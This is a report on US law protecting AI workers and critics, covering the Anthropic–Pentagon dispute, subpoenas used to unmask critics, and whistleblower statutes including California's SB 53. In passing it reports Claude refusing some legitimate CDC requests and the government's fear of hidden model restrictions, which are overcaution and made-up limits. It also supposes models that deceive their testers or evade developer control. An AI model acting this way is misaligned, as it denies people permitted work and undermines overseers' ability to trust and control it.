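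The broader reading matters to other suppliers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that this reading gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

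### The government's best arguments

The Pentagon can make a serious case without showing that Anthropic planned sabotage. Armed forces need to know that their equipment will work in an emergency. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack can hardly wait for a supplier's permission. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials, legislators and courts should decide what the military may do, and that a company that adds its own limits takes part of that decision away from them.

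The Pentagon is also entitled to choose its suppliers, and Lin and Anthropic both accepted this. Government lawyers argued that ending direct contracts would not be enough, because Anthropic could still supply Claude as a subcontractor. Excluding it from subcontracts too is a logical solution. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules appear to provide ways to handle risky subcontractors.

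Courts give the government extra freedom when it acts as a customer, using the same balancing test they apply to its employees. Lin held that the test did not apply, because a government-wide ban and an order to private companies go far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under it anyway.

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might in future build undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce its private view of morality, endangering soldiers and civilians, according to Lawfare's account of the July hearing. AI models are difficult to inspect, so tests might miss a hidden restriction. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and there was no evidence of malice, but the incident shows that safeguards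 designed for the public can obstruct legitimate government work.

A company's stated values are some evidence of how it will train its next model, so the Pentagon's concern had some basis. However, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed in that officials did not trust it, partly because of what it had said in public. If public criticism is enough to make a supplier a suspected saboteur, officials can exclude almost any critic. At the hearing, a government lawyer would not say whether officials could lawfully cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the President.

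The government's conduct also suggests that it did not see Anthropic as a saboteur. Michael was still trying to agree on a contract with Anthropic after the designation. From April, officials discussed with Anthropic how to use its newer model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying it. The Pentagon's arguments are good reasons to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons to treat Anthropic as an enemy.

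### The employees' brief

Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in court. Thirty-eight people who work on AI signed, by name and in a personal capacity, an amicus brief, which lets people who are not parties to a case offer the judges relevant arguments or expertise. The OpenAI and Google employees also filed amicus briefs in the D.C. case on 13 March and 22 April. OpenAI and Google were among the suppliers replacing Anthropic at the Pentagon, so their employees were arguing against the companies' commercial interest.

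They argued that punishing Anthropic would "chill open deliberation" and professional debate about the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them. The people it would be most likely to deter are the best placed to understand the technology and how it might be catastrophically misused. If they stop openly discussing the technology's limits, officials and the public lose some of their best-informed advice.

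Lin cited the brief to support her finding that the government's measures would deter an ordinary speaker. The brief could be of little help on causation, which decided the D.C. case, because AI engineers have no special knowledge of why Hegseth acted.

The brief is better evidence of what AI workers feared than of how many stopped speaking out. Its signers were still speaking out, as were the hundreds who joined "We Will Not Be Divided" after the government acted. Trade associations separately told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

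Anthropic's many supporters in the D.C. case did not persuade the majority. They included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians. Clearinghouse lists only one brief supporting the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

### What the rulings mean for individual critics

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects public advocacy about AI safety, even during contract talks. Their reasoning on this point does not depend on the speaker being a company, so it should also help an engineer or academic who makes the same arguments as Amodei. But Lin's ruling does not bind other judges, while the D.C. panel's decision binds the federal trial court in Washington unless the full appeals court overturns it.

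Individuals will probably find it harder than Anthropic did to prove why the government acted. Anthropic had the Pentagon's internal memo, months of emails and angry public posts by the officials responsible, and it still lost in one court. Officials who quietly stop hiring an outspoken consultant may leave no such evidence. Few individuals could afford to fight in two courts.

The D.C. ruling also creates a particular risk for critics who refuse work they object to. Suppose a researcher on a Pentagon contract publicly condemns mass surveillance and declines to work on it. Officials could end the contract and give the refusal as their reason, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A researcher who voiced the same criticism but did the work would have a stronger retaliation claim.

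Neither ruling limits what a private employer can do, so Anthropic's victory in California would not help staff whose company silenced them to keep a Pentagon contract. The dispute may even have given companies more reason to silence staff. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns, and those suppliers have now seen that raising them can harm a company.

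## Can the government punish or identify an individual critic?

The US government generally may not punish people for criticising it or force them to sign their names when they do, but federal agencies have obtained anonymous critics' names from technology companies without asking a judge. Although no known target was an AI worker, many AI workers depend on the government for a salary, contract, security clearance or visa, and the courts protect some of them much better than others.

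### The right to speak without a name

In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court's first major case on anonymity, state officials demanded the names of the civil rights group's local members. The group showed that members had lost jobs and faced threats after earlier disclosures, and the Court held that Alabama could not have the list. It rejected the state's argument that private citizens were responsible for those reprisals, because the reprisals would follow from the state's own demand for the names. AI workers could make the same argument if officials demanded the names of a letter's anonymous signers and employers then punished them.

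In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule requiring handbills to carry the names and addresses of the people behind them. *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) extended the protection to leaflets against a local school tax. Margaret McIntyre had handed out the leaflets, some signed only "concerned parents and tax payers", and Ohio fined her $100. The Court threw out the fine, recognising that people may withhold their names because they fear economic or official retaliation or social rejection, or because they want privacy.

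The right to anonymity has limits. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Supreme Court held that Washington State could generally publish the names of people who signed a petition to force a referendum, because the state needed to detect fraud in a legal process. Signers could still keep their names secret if they showed a reasonable probability that disclosure would lead to threats, harassment or reprisals. An open letter about AI has no legal effect, so the government would have less reason to publish the signers' names.

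### When courts unmask an anonymous speaker

A company that wants to sue an anonymous critic first has to find out who the critic is, and usually asks a court to order a website to reveal the name. In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a software company wanted to identify someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court said that a company in this position must do four things:

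1. Try to notify the speaker and allow time for a reply.
2. Identify the exact statements it objects to.
3. Produce evidence for each part of its legal claim.
4. Show that its case is strong enough, and its need for the name great enough, to outweigh the right to speak anonymously.

Dendrite failed because it had not shown that the posts harmed it.

Delaware's highest court adopted a simpler test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), after a town councillor sued over insulting comments on a blog. The person suing must try to notify the speaker and produce enough evidence to survive an early motion to end the case without a trial. The councillor lost because readers would have taken the comments as opinion. Other states use versions of these two tests, and the U.S. Supreme Court has never chosen between them.

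Both tests give more protection to an AI employee who calls a laboratory reckless than to one who publishes its unreleased test results. Calling the laboratory reckless is an opinion, but publishing the results may break a non-disclosure agreement, and the laboratory could prove the breach with the contract and the published document.

Criminal investigators have to meet a lower standard. In 2017, a grand jury in Arizona investigating possible fraud by a government contractor sought the names of people who had reviewed the company anonymously on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers. The reviewers were possible witnesses, not suspects. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ordered Glassdoor to comply because nothing showed bad faith in the investigation. It did not apply anything like the *Dendrite* test.

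### How an administrative subpoena works

An administrative subpoena requires even less preparation, because an agency can issue one without a judge or a grand jury. Many federal agencies have this power, and they need no probable cause to believe that anyone broke the law, according to Ayoub and James (2026), in *No Warrant, No Problem*. The process usually goes like this:

1. An official signs a demand for a user's records and sends it to a technology company.
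2. The company decides whether to warn the user. Google, Meta and Reddit say they normally do, with exceptions such as legal orders not to.
3. The user, who often has only 10 to 14 days, can object to the company and ask a court to cancel the subpoena, which lawyers call a motion to quash.
4. If the company refuses to comply, the agency must drop the demand or ask a court to enforce it.

The company therefore has more power than many users realise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has urged large platforms to refuse all such demands from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) until a court orders them to comply. The user may still lose if the company refuses. Under *United States v. Powell* (1964), courts generally enforce a subpoena if the investigation has a legitimate purpose, the records are relevant, and the agency doesn't already have them and has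 followed the required steps.

Federal privacy law limits what the agency can get from an email or social media company with an administrative subpoena. It can obtain basic subscriber information, such as a name, address, IP address, payment details and login times. It can't obtain the content of messages and, according to ACLU of DC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), it can't obtain location records or detailed activity logs either. But basic subscriber information may be enough to identify someone who posts under a pseudonym.

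DHS has relied heavily on a customs law, section 1509 of Title 19, which lets it demand records about imports, duties and related matters. The department's inspector general found in 2017 that border officials had misused this power, after Twitter sued over an attempt to unmask one of the department's critics. EFF says in its own court complaint that no court has upheld using the law against online critics.

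### What happened to critics of ICE

Most of the recent evidence concerns critics of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency within DHS. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that DHS had sent hundreds of administrative subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord in recent months. DHS wanted details about accounts that had criticised ICE or revealed where its agents were. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of the demands, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

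DHS has often backed down when users challenged its subpoenas. In October 2025, a retired man in the Philadelphia area emailed a government lawyer and asked for "common sense and decency" in an Afghan man's asylum case. DHS sent Google a subpoena within hours. Two federal agents and a local police officer later questioned the retiree at his home, according to Military.com's *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism*. He went to court in early February 2026, and DHS withdrew the subpoena within days.

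His lawyers said it was at least the fifth such case they knew of. In ACLU's *Notice of Dismissal* (2026), they quoted a former Google official who called the tactic "mooting and scooting". When the government withdraws the subpoena, the user's objection becomes moot, so no judge rules on it and officials can use the same kind of subpoena on someone else.

EFF keeps a list of known demands that DHS has made to technology companies since early 2025. By August 2026, DHS had fully withdrawn nine of the 15 listed demands, and companies had handed over data in response to three. T-Mobile handed over data on the day DHS issued its demand, which covered the Minnesota journalist Georgia Fort and others. Google did not warn Amandla Thomas-Johnson, a doctoral student who had briefly attended a pro-Palestinian protest, before giving ICE data about him.

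The list probably makes resistance look more successful than it is. Subpoenas mostly become public when a user receives a warning and sues, and users who sue are the most likely to have the subpoena withdrawn. A user whose provider complied quietly might never appear on the list.

Even a company that resists a summons may leave it to users to challenge it in court. In 2025, Meta privately told ICE that it would not act on one summons until it knew more about the investigation. It then told the affected users that it would comply unless they went to court within 10 days, as EFF (2026) found from government records. The users went to court with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and ICE withdrew the summons.

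### From agency subpoenas to grand juries

The government has since turned to grand juries. The Intercept (2026) reported in April that prosecutors had ordered Reddit to appear before one in Washington, D.C., in an effort to identify an ICE critic. DHS had already withdrawn an administrative subpoena about a Reddit user called "Tired_Thumb", and according to EFF, a grand jury subpoena replaced it.

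Prosecutors, rather than grand jurors, normally request grand jury subpoenas. They do so without a judge's oversight, and secrecy rules make the subpoenas harder to challenge, according to ACLU of DC's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026). Subpoenas described in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* required the companies to deliver the records to an ICE office.

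On 16 November 2026, four anonymous social media users sued to stop an inquiry called Investigation 18. They say prosecutors sent Bluesky, X and Meta at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to identify people who had criticised ICE. They call the inquiry a bad-faith attempt to gather intelligence on dissenters, the kind of argument the Glassdoor ruling left open. The government has until 14 December to respond, and the court will hear the request for a preliminary injunction on 6 January 2027, according to *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026).

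ICE denies that it is trying to suppress speech. It told Robinson that it investigates "all credible threats" to its employees and their families. That explanation is plausible in some cases. One account on EFF's list had posted address information about an ICE officer, and although the information was already public, someone could have used it to find the officer's home. But protecting officers doesn't explain a subpoena about a polite email asking for decency.

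The government has also pursued people who gave their names. In January 2026, David Streever emailed Todd Lyons, then the acting head of ICE, comparing him to a Nazi official and telling him, "You will never know peace." The full passage, quoted in OPB's *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* (2026), predicts that Lyons's own conscience will torment him, though that sentence might sound like a threat on its own. Agents went to Streever's home and then to a hotel where he was staying. He sued, and in September a judge barred the government from making further threats against him (Joffe-Block, *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email*, 2026).

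### Two cases that could clarify the rules

In *Doe v. Mullin*, a court could finally decide whether DHS may use the customs law to identify critics. The plaintiff is a Canadian who lives in Canada and criticises President Trump under a pseudonym. DHS sent Google a summons for all records relating to the email account linked to his X profile, including his location. He says he has not entered the United States since 2015 and did not import or export anything during the period DHS asked about. Google had not complied with the summons when he sued on 4 May 2026.

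The judge had not ruled on the summons by mid-November. The government had until 1 December to answer the complaint, and the next conference is on 19 January 2027, according to the docket in Gil's *Doe v. Mullin* (2026). The government has also objected to the man suing under a pseudonym. The judge provisionally allowed it but was unsure whether it was appropriate, so the man may have to give up the anonymity he is suing to protect if he wants to continue the case.

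EFF sued DHS and ICE in April 2026 to obtain the rules and legal advice behind their subpoenas. Four months later, EFF said DHS had been slow to respond to its records requests and lawsuits. Until a court orders DHS to release those records, outsiders can't tell how many critics it has tried to identify.

### Could this happen to AI workers?

None of the targets on EFF's list is described as an AI worker. Several are anonymous accounts, so one might belong to an AI worker, but there is no evidence of that. The AI workers in the most similar position are the unnamed signers of the ICEout.tech letter. There is no public record of a subpoena about that letter or "We Will Not Be Divided".

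If officials wanted the names behind such a letter, an administrative subpoena to an email company could reveal who owned a particular account, but not what they had written in a sign-up form. A warrant could get the form responses if a judge found probable cause of a crime. Prosecutors might also send a grand jury subpoena directly to the organisers, who could cite *NAACP v. Alabama* in reply. Organisers who had deleted the names as a routine precaution would have nothing to hand over, but deleting them after a subpoena arrived could be a crime.

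### Government staff and contractors

A public agency can punish its employees' speech more easily than other people's. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for a letter to a newspaper that criticised its spending. The Supreme Court ruled for him after weighing a citizen's interest in discussing public affairs against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. Courts still use this balancing test.

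In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, so courts do not apply the balancing test to that speech. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, had claimed that his superiors punished him for writing a memo that said a search warrant relied on false statements.

The Constitution does not protect a government scientist who tests AI models and warns a manager in an official report that one is dangerous. A court will at least weigh whether the scientist is protected when making the same point in a newspaper article, if it is written as a citizen and without confidential information. Whistleblower statutes protect some of the official warnings that the Constitution does not.

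In 2025, more than 180 current and former staff of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) signed a letter warning that the administration's changes could lead to another disaster like Hurricane Katrina. Most withheld their names. The next day, FEMA began putting staff who had signed by name on leave.

Contractors have similar protection. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish haulier who often criticised his county's commissioners said they had ended his contract in retaliation. The Supreme Court held that he could sue and that courts should apply a version of the *Pickering* balance. It did not decide whether people applying for a new contract have the same right. An AI evaluator therefore has a clearer claim if the government ends an existing contract over their criticism than if it refuses them a new one.

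### Security clearances

Critics who need access to secret information are in a weaker position. The Navy denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, who worked at a submarine base, and removed him from his job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. Courts have followed *Egan* in many later disputes, though some judges still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution.

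A clearance can also restrict what someone publishes for the rest of their life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

In April 2025, President Trump revoked the security clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency until Trump dismissed him in 2020 for contradicting his claims of election fraud. Trump also ordered an investigation of Krebs's time in government and suspended clearances held by people at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, SentinelOne, which sells AI-based security software. Krebs resigned from SentinelOne a week later, saying he needed to fight the order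 himself.

The suspensions affected colleagues who had said nothing. An AI company with classified contracts would have a strong business reason to distance itself from an outspoken employee if it feared the same treatment. A court may still intervene. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked the government from enforcing its summary revocation of whistleblower lawyer Mark Zaid's security clearance. The judge distinguished an individual security assessment, which *Egan* shields from judicial review, from punishing a lawyer for representing his clients.

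### Visas and immigration status

The First Amendment protects noncitizens who live in the United States, but the government has wide discretion over whom it admits. In December 2025, the State Department began telling applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas to make their social media profiles public so that officials could review them. An engineer who signed a letter by name and posted about it could therefore have to let a consular officer see those posts when renewing a visa abroad.

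Students and academics have already lost their immigration status over political speech. In September 2025, Judge William Young ruled in *AAUP v. Rubio* that officials had violated the First Amendment by arresting and trying to deport noncitizens for pro-Palestinian views. Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* reports that he planned to have courts presume any change to a covered person's immigration status was retaliation, unless the government showed a proper reason. This applied only to people who belonged to the American Association of University Professors or the Middle East Studies Association when the groups sued in March 2025. It might protect a foreign AI researcher at a university, but almost certainly not an engineer at an AI laboratory.

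The State Department also said in 2025 that it would deny visas to people who had worked in content moderation, fact-checking, misinformation research or "trust and safety" (protecting a platform's users from abuse). Some employees of AI companies do this kind of work. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a judge temporarily blocked the policy in July 2026 because it probably targeted people for protected views and work. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026) points out that some of the people affected had worked to keep child sexual abuse material off the internet.

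In a separate lawsuit, three labour unions are challenging the government's monitoring of noncitizens' social media. One of them, the Communications Workers of America, includes some Google staff among its members. In October 2026, the court allowed the case to continue (Femia, 2026, *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*).

### Pressure through an employer

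Officials who can't lawfully punish a private employee might ask the employer to do it. The Supreme Court limited this in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association said that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because she opposed its views on guns. The justices unanimously held that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten companies into punishing its speech.

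Suppose a Pentagon official phones an AI company and hints that its contract depends on dismissing an engineer who signed a letter. That would probably be unconstitutional under *Vullo*, but the engineer would still have to learn about the call and prove that it caused the dismissal. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) said that officials had pressed social media companies into removing their posts, and they lost largely because they could not link the removals to that pressure.

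Even a critic who proves the threat may receive no money. The NRA won in the Supreme Court, but an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was personally immune because the law wasn't clear enough when she acted. Getting money from a federal official is harder still, because the Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) that people can't claim damages from individual federal officers for First Amendment retaliation. A court can order officials to stop, but that wouldn't require a private employer to rehire anyone.

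Orders of this kind can still help. The government pressed Facebook to remove a group, and Apple to remove an app, that people used to track ICE activity. In April 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials had probably coerced the companies with "thinly veiled threats", according to Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026). His order in May required the government to notify both companies of the injunction, so they would know officials could no longer press them on the matter.

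### How well documented each risk is

The table grades the evidence for each risk. A risk is graded "only feared" if no public case shows it happening to an individual AI worker or in a closely similar situation.

| Risk to an individual critic | Closest known case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials demand a critic's name from a technology company | Anonymous critics of ICE | Documented elsewhere |
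| Agents visit or warn a critic | David Streever; the Philadelphia retiree | Documented elsewhere |
| An agency disciplines staff who sign a letter | FEMA in 2025 | Documented elsewhere |
| An agency drops a critical contractor | Anthropic, though courts disagree about the motive | Documented in AI work for a company; only feared for individuals |
| The President removes clearances from a critic and colleagues | Chris Krebs and SentinelOne | Documented elsewhere |
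| Officials deny or revoke a visa because of someone's views or work | Students, academics and content moderators | Documented elsewhere |
| Officials press an AI company to dismiss a critic | Pressure on Facebook and Apple to remove ICE-tracking tools | Only feared |
| The government obtains a letter's secret signatures | Alabama's failed demand for the NAACP's members | Only feared |

Hundreds of AI workers publicly opposed ICE or the Pentagon under their own names in 2026, and there is no public report of the government punishing any of them. This is the best evidence that the risk to an ordinary signer is currently low, since officials could have identified them without a subpoena. It is weaker evidence for noncitizens and clearance holders, because a consulate or security office can deny a visa or clearance without revealing that a signature influenced the decision.

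## Which US laws protect AI employees now?

Employees of private companies who report dangerous AI must rely on a patchwork of federal and state statutes, as Sayidali and colleagues describe, because no single US law protects them. Most of these statutes apply only to reports of lawbreaking. An AI employee who reports fraud to the right agency is well protected, while one who tells a newspaper about a dangerous but legal experiment has almost no protection.

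### Dangerous but legal

Whistleblower statutes typically require workers to reasonably believe that their employer broke a law, though they may turn out to be wrong. A factory worker who sees solvent going into a river can cite pollution rules, but a researcher who sees a laboratory training a model that deceives its testers may have no law to cite, because building such a model is generally legal.

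"A Right to Warn" criticized this gap in 2024. In a later letter supporting a federal bill, 22 advocacy groups wrote that technology insiders had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody broke a law. A government scientist who tests a company's model can therefore have more protection for warning about it than the engineers who built it.

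Private employees who warn of a danger can still seek protection by showing that it also involves a legal violation, such as a false statement to investors, or by relying on one of the few state laws that protect warnings about danger itself.

### Federal law

The table lists the main federal protections for private-sector AI workers.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can disclose or do | Protected recipients | Remedy |
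|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies and some of their contractors | Report suspected shareholder fraud, certain other frauds and violations of securities rules | A supervisor or internal investigator, a federal agency, Congress | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses and legal fees |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of listed or unlisted companies | Report suspected securities violations | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees |
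| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone with information about a possible securities violation | Communicate about it without interference | SEC staff | The SEC can penalise whoever interfered |
| Trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual, including a contractor | Reveal a trade secret solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims |
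| National Labor Relations Act, section 7 | Most private employees, but not supervisors or independent contractors | Act together over pay and working conditions | Colleagues, the employer and often the public | Reinstatement and back pay through the National Labor Relations Board |

### Fraud against investors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron. It covers public companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it can also protect employees of a public company's private contractors.

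The act requires relatively little proof from workers. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that workers must show their report contributed to the punishment, but need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate. But they have only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

A safety problem falls under Sarbanes-Oxley only if it involves one of the frauds or securities violations that the act names. Suppose a listed company tells shareholders that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, and an employee discovers that the company skipped the tests for one model. The employee could reasonably suspect that the company had misled its investors. If the company had never mentioned testing, the employee would probably have no claim, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

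The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to unlisted companies, because they sell shares to private investors and may not deceive them. But it protects only employees who report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations and lost his job before he had told the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him.

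Because of that ruling, staff at unlisted laboratories who report securities fraud only to a manager probably have to rely on state law. Dodd-Frank doesn't protect them unless they report to the SEC, and Sarbanes-Oxley probably doesn't cover their company. If a tip to the SEC leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it can also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected.

### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

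SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording can violate the rule even if the company never enforces the contract. The rule also applies to private companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that paid $225,000 in 2023 because its exit agreements required departing staff to give up any whistleblower award.

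In July 2024 whistleblowers used this rule against OpenAI. In a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, which the Washington Post published, they made four main allegations about the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
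- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to waive the right to whistleblower awards.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every such agreement and tell current and former staff about their rights, and to fine it for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. No SEC penalty over the complaint is publicly known.

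Even a successful complaint would have limited effects, because Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. A contract with a clear exception for such reports could still forbid an employee to tell a journalist about a dangerous experiment. The SEC enforces the rule, and workers generally can't sue under it.

### Trade secrets

Since 2016, federal law has let people reveal a trade secret to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official without liability under any federal or state trade-secret law. They must do so in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This makes a lawyer a sensible first contact for an AI employee, who often can't explain a problem without describing a secret training method or test result.

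As worded, the immunity doesn't cover an employee who reports a danger without suspecting a violation. It applies to claims under trade-secret law but doesn't mention breach-of-contract claims. It also doesn't stop the company from firing the employee.

The law gives companies a reason to tell staff about the immunity. If a company mentions it neither in an employee's confidentiality agreement nor in a policy the agreement refers to, the company can't recover extra damages or legal fees when it sues that employee.

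### Acting together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. It covers two engineers who jointly object to unsafe overtime, as well as colleagues who compare salaries. An employee has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which can order reinstatement and back pay.

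Supervisors have no such right. The act defines them by their authority to use independent judgement in matters such as hiring, disciplining or directing other people. A research lead who assigns work to six colleagues may therefore be a supervisor, whatever their job title. This rule excludes some of the most senior AI staff, whose names would add the most credibility to a letter.

It is also unclear whether section 7 covers a protest about a customer or a weapon. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected workers who wanted to distribute a newsletter discussing the minimum wage and a proposed change to union law. The Court reasoned that workers could seek to improve their position through politics as well as through their employer. But it added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees to be protected.

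An older Supreme Court decision, from 1953, is less encouraging. During a dispute over a new contract, technicians at a television station handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. A company could compare those technicians to AI researchers who publicly criticised a model without connecting the criticism to their own working conditions.

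In 2019 Google dismissed several employees, some of whom had protested against its work for US border authorities. Google said they had broken data security rules. National Labor Relations Board lawyers pursued a case over some of the dismissals, but the parties settled before the board decided whether those dismissals broke labor law.

### State law

State laws fill some of the federal gaps. The table covers those in force in December 2026 that matter most to AI workers.

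| Law | Who it covers | Protected content | Protected recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees, public or private | Suspected violation of a law or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Damages, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California Labor Code 1101 and 1102 | Employees | Political activity | Anyone | Damages |
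| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for the most serious AI risks | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act's safety rules | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | Damages, a court order and legal fees |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Much the same staff as SB 53 | Catastrophic danger, defined more narrowly | Not listed | A state penalty of up to $1,000 and a court order |
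| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Suspected violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages |

### California's general protections

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the broadest whistleblower law for most AI staff, because so many leading laboratories are in the state. According to a state notice reproduced in CSU Dominguez Hills' *Whistleblower Protection Act*, it covers reports of violations of any state or federal statute, or of any local, state or federal rule. Employees can complain to a manager without going to the government. Shouse Law Group puts the civil fine at up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, though for a well-paid engineer the lost salary and equity would usually be worth far more.

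Section 1102.5 also helps people who report anonymously. It forbids employers to punish a worker for reporting a violation, even if they only believe that the worker has done so or might. A worker whose manager guesses who sent an unsigned report doesn't have to prove that the manager knew. The worker still needs evidence that the guess led to the punishment, which may be hard to find if the manager kept the guess private.

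Sections 1101 and 1102 protect employees' political activity, whether or not they have reported any wrongdoing. Section 1101 bars employers from making rules that forbid staff to take part in politics or that tend to control their political activities, according to the employment law firm Littler. Section 1102, as reproduced by FindLaw, says employers may not threaten to dismiss staff to make them follow or avoid any course of political action.

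*Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979) concerned a telephone company accused of discriminating against gay workers. California's Supreme Court held in that case that protected political activity is not limited to party politics, as the California Attorney General noted in a later opinion. Plaintiff Magazine's *Let's talk politics* describes a more recent case in which a court counted an employee's advocacy on same-sex marriage as political activity. It also explains that employees can sue under either section, which the state's Supreme Court has confirmed twice.

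This gives private employees in California some of the protection that the First Amendment gives people only against the government. But an employer can still discipline someone whose politics significantly disrupt its business or their own work, according to Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester*.

### SB 53

California was the first state to pass a whistleblower law specifically for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

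SB 53 partly closes the gap for dangers that break no law. A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but it must result from a catastrophic risk. The bill defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

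- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

If an employee expects a model to help an attacker kill 40 people, the expected harm is below the threshold. An employee who believes that a chatbot will encourage hundreds of vulnerable users to harm themselves isn't covered either, because those are separate incidents and the chatbot's behaviour isn't on the list. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

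The employee needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger exists, so the protection applies even if no disaster happens. SB 53 uses model size to decide which companies are covered, but its whistleblower chapter applies to risks from any of those companies' general-purpose models, not only the largest.

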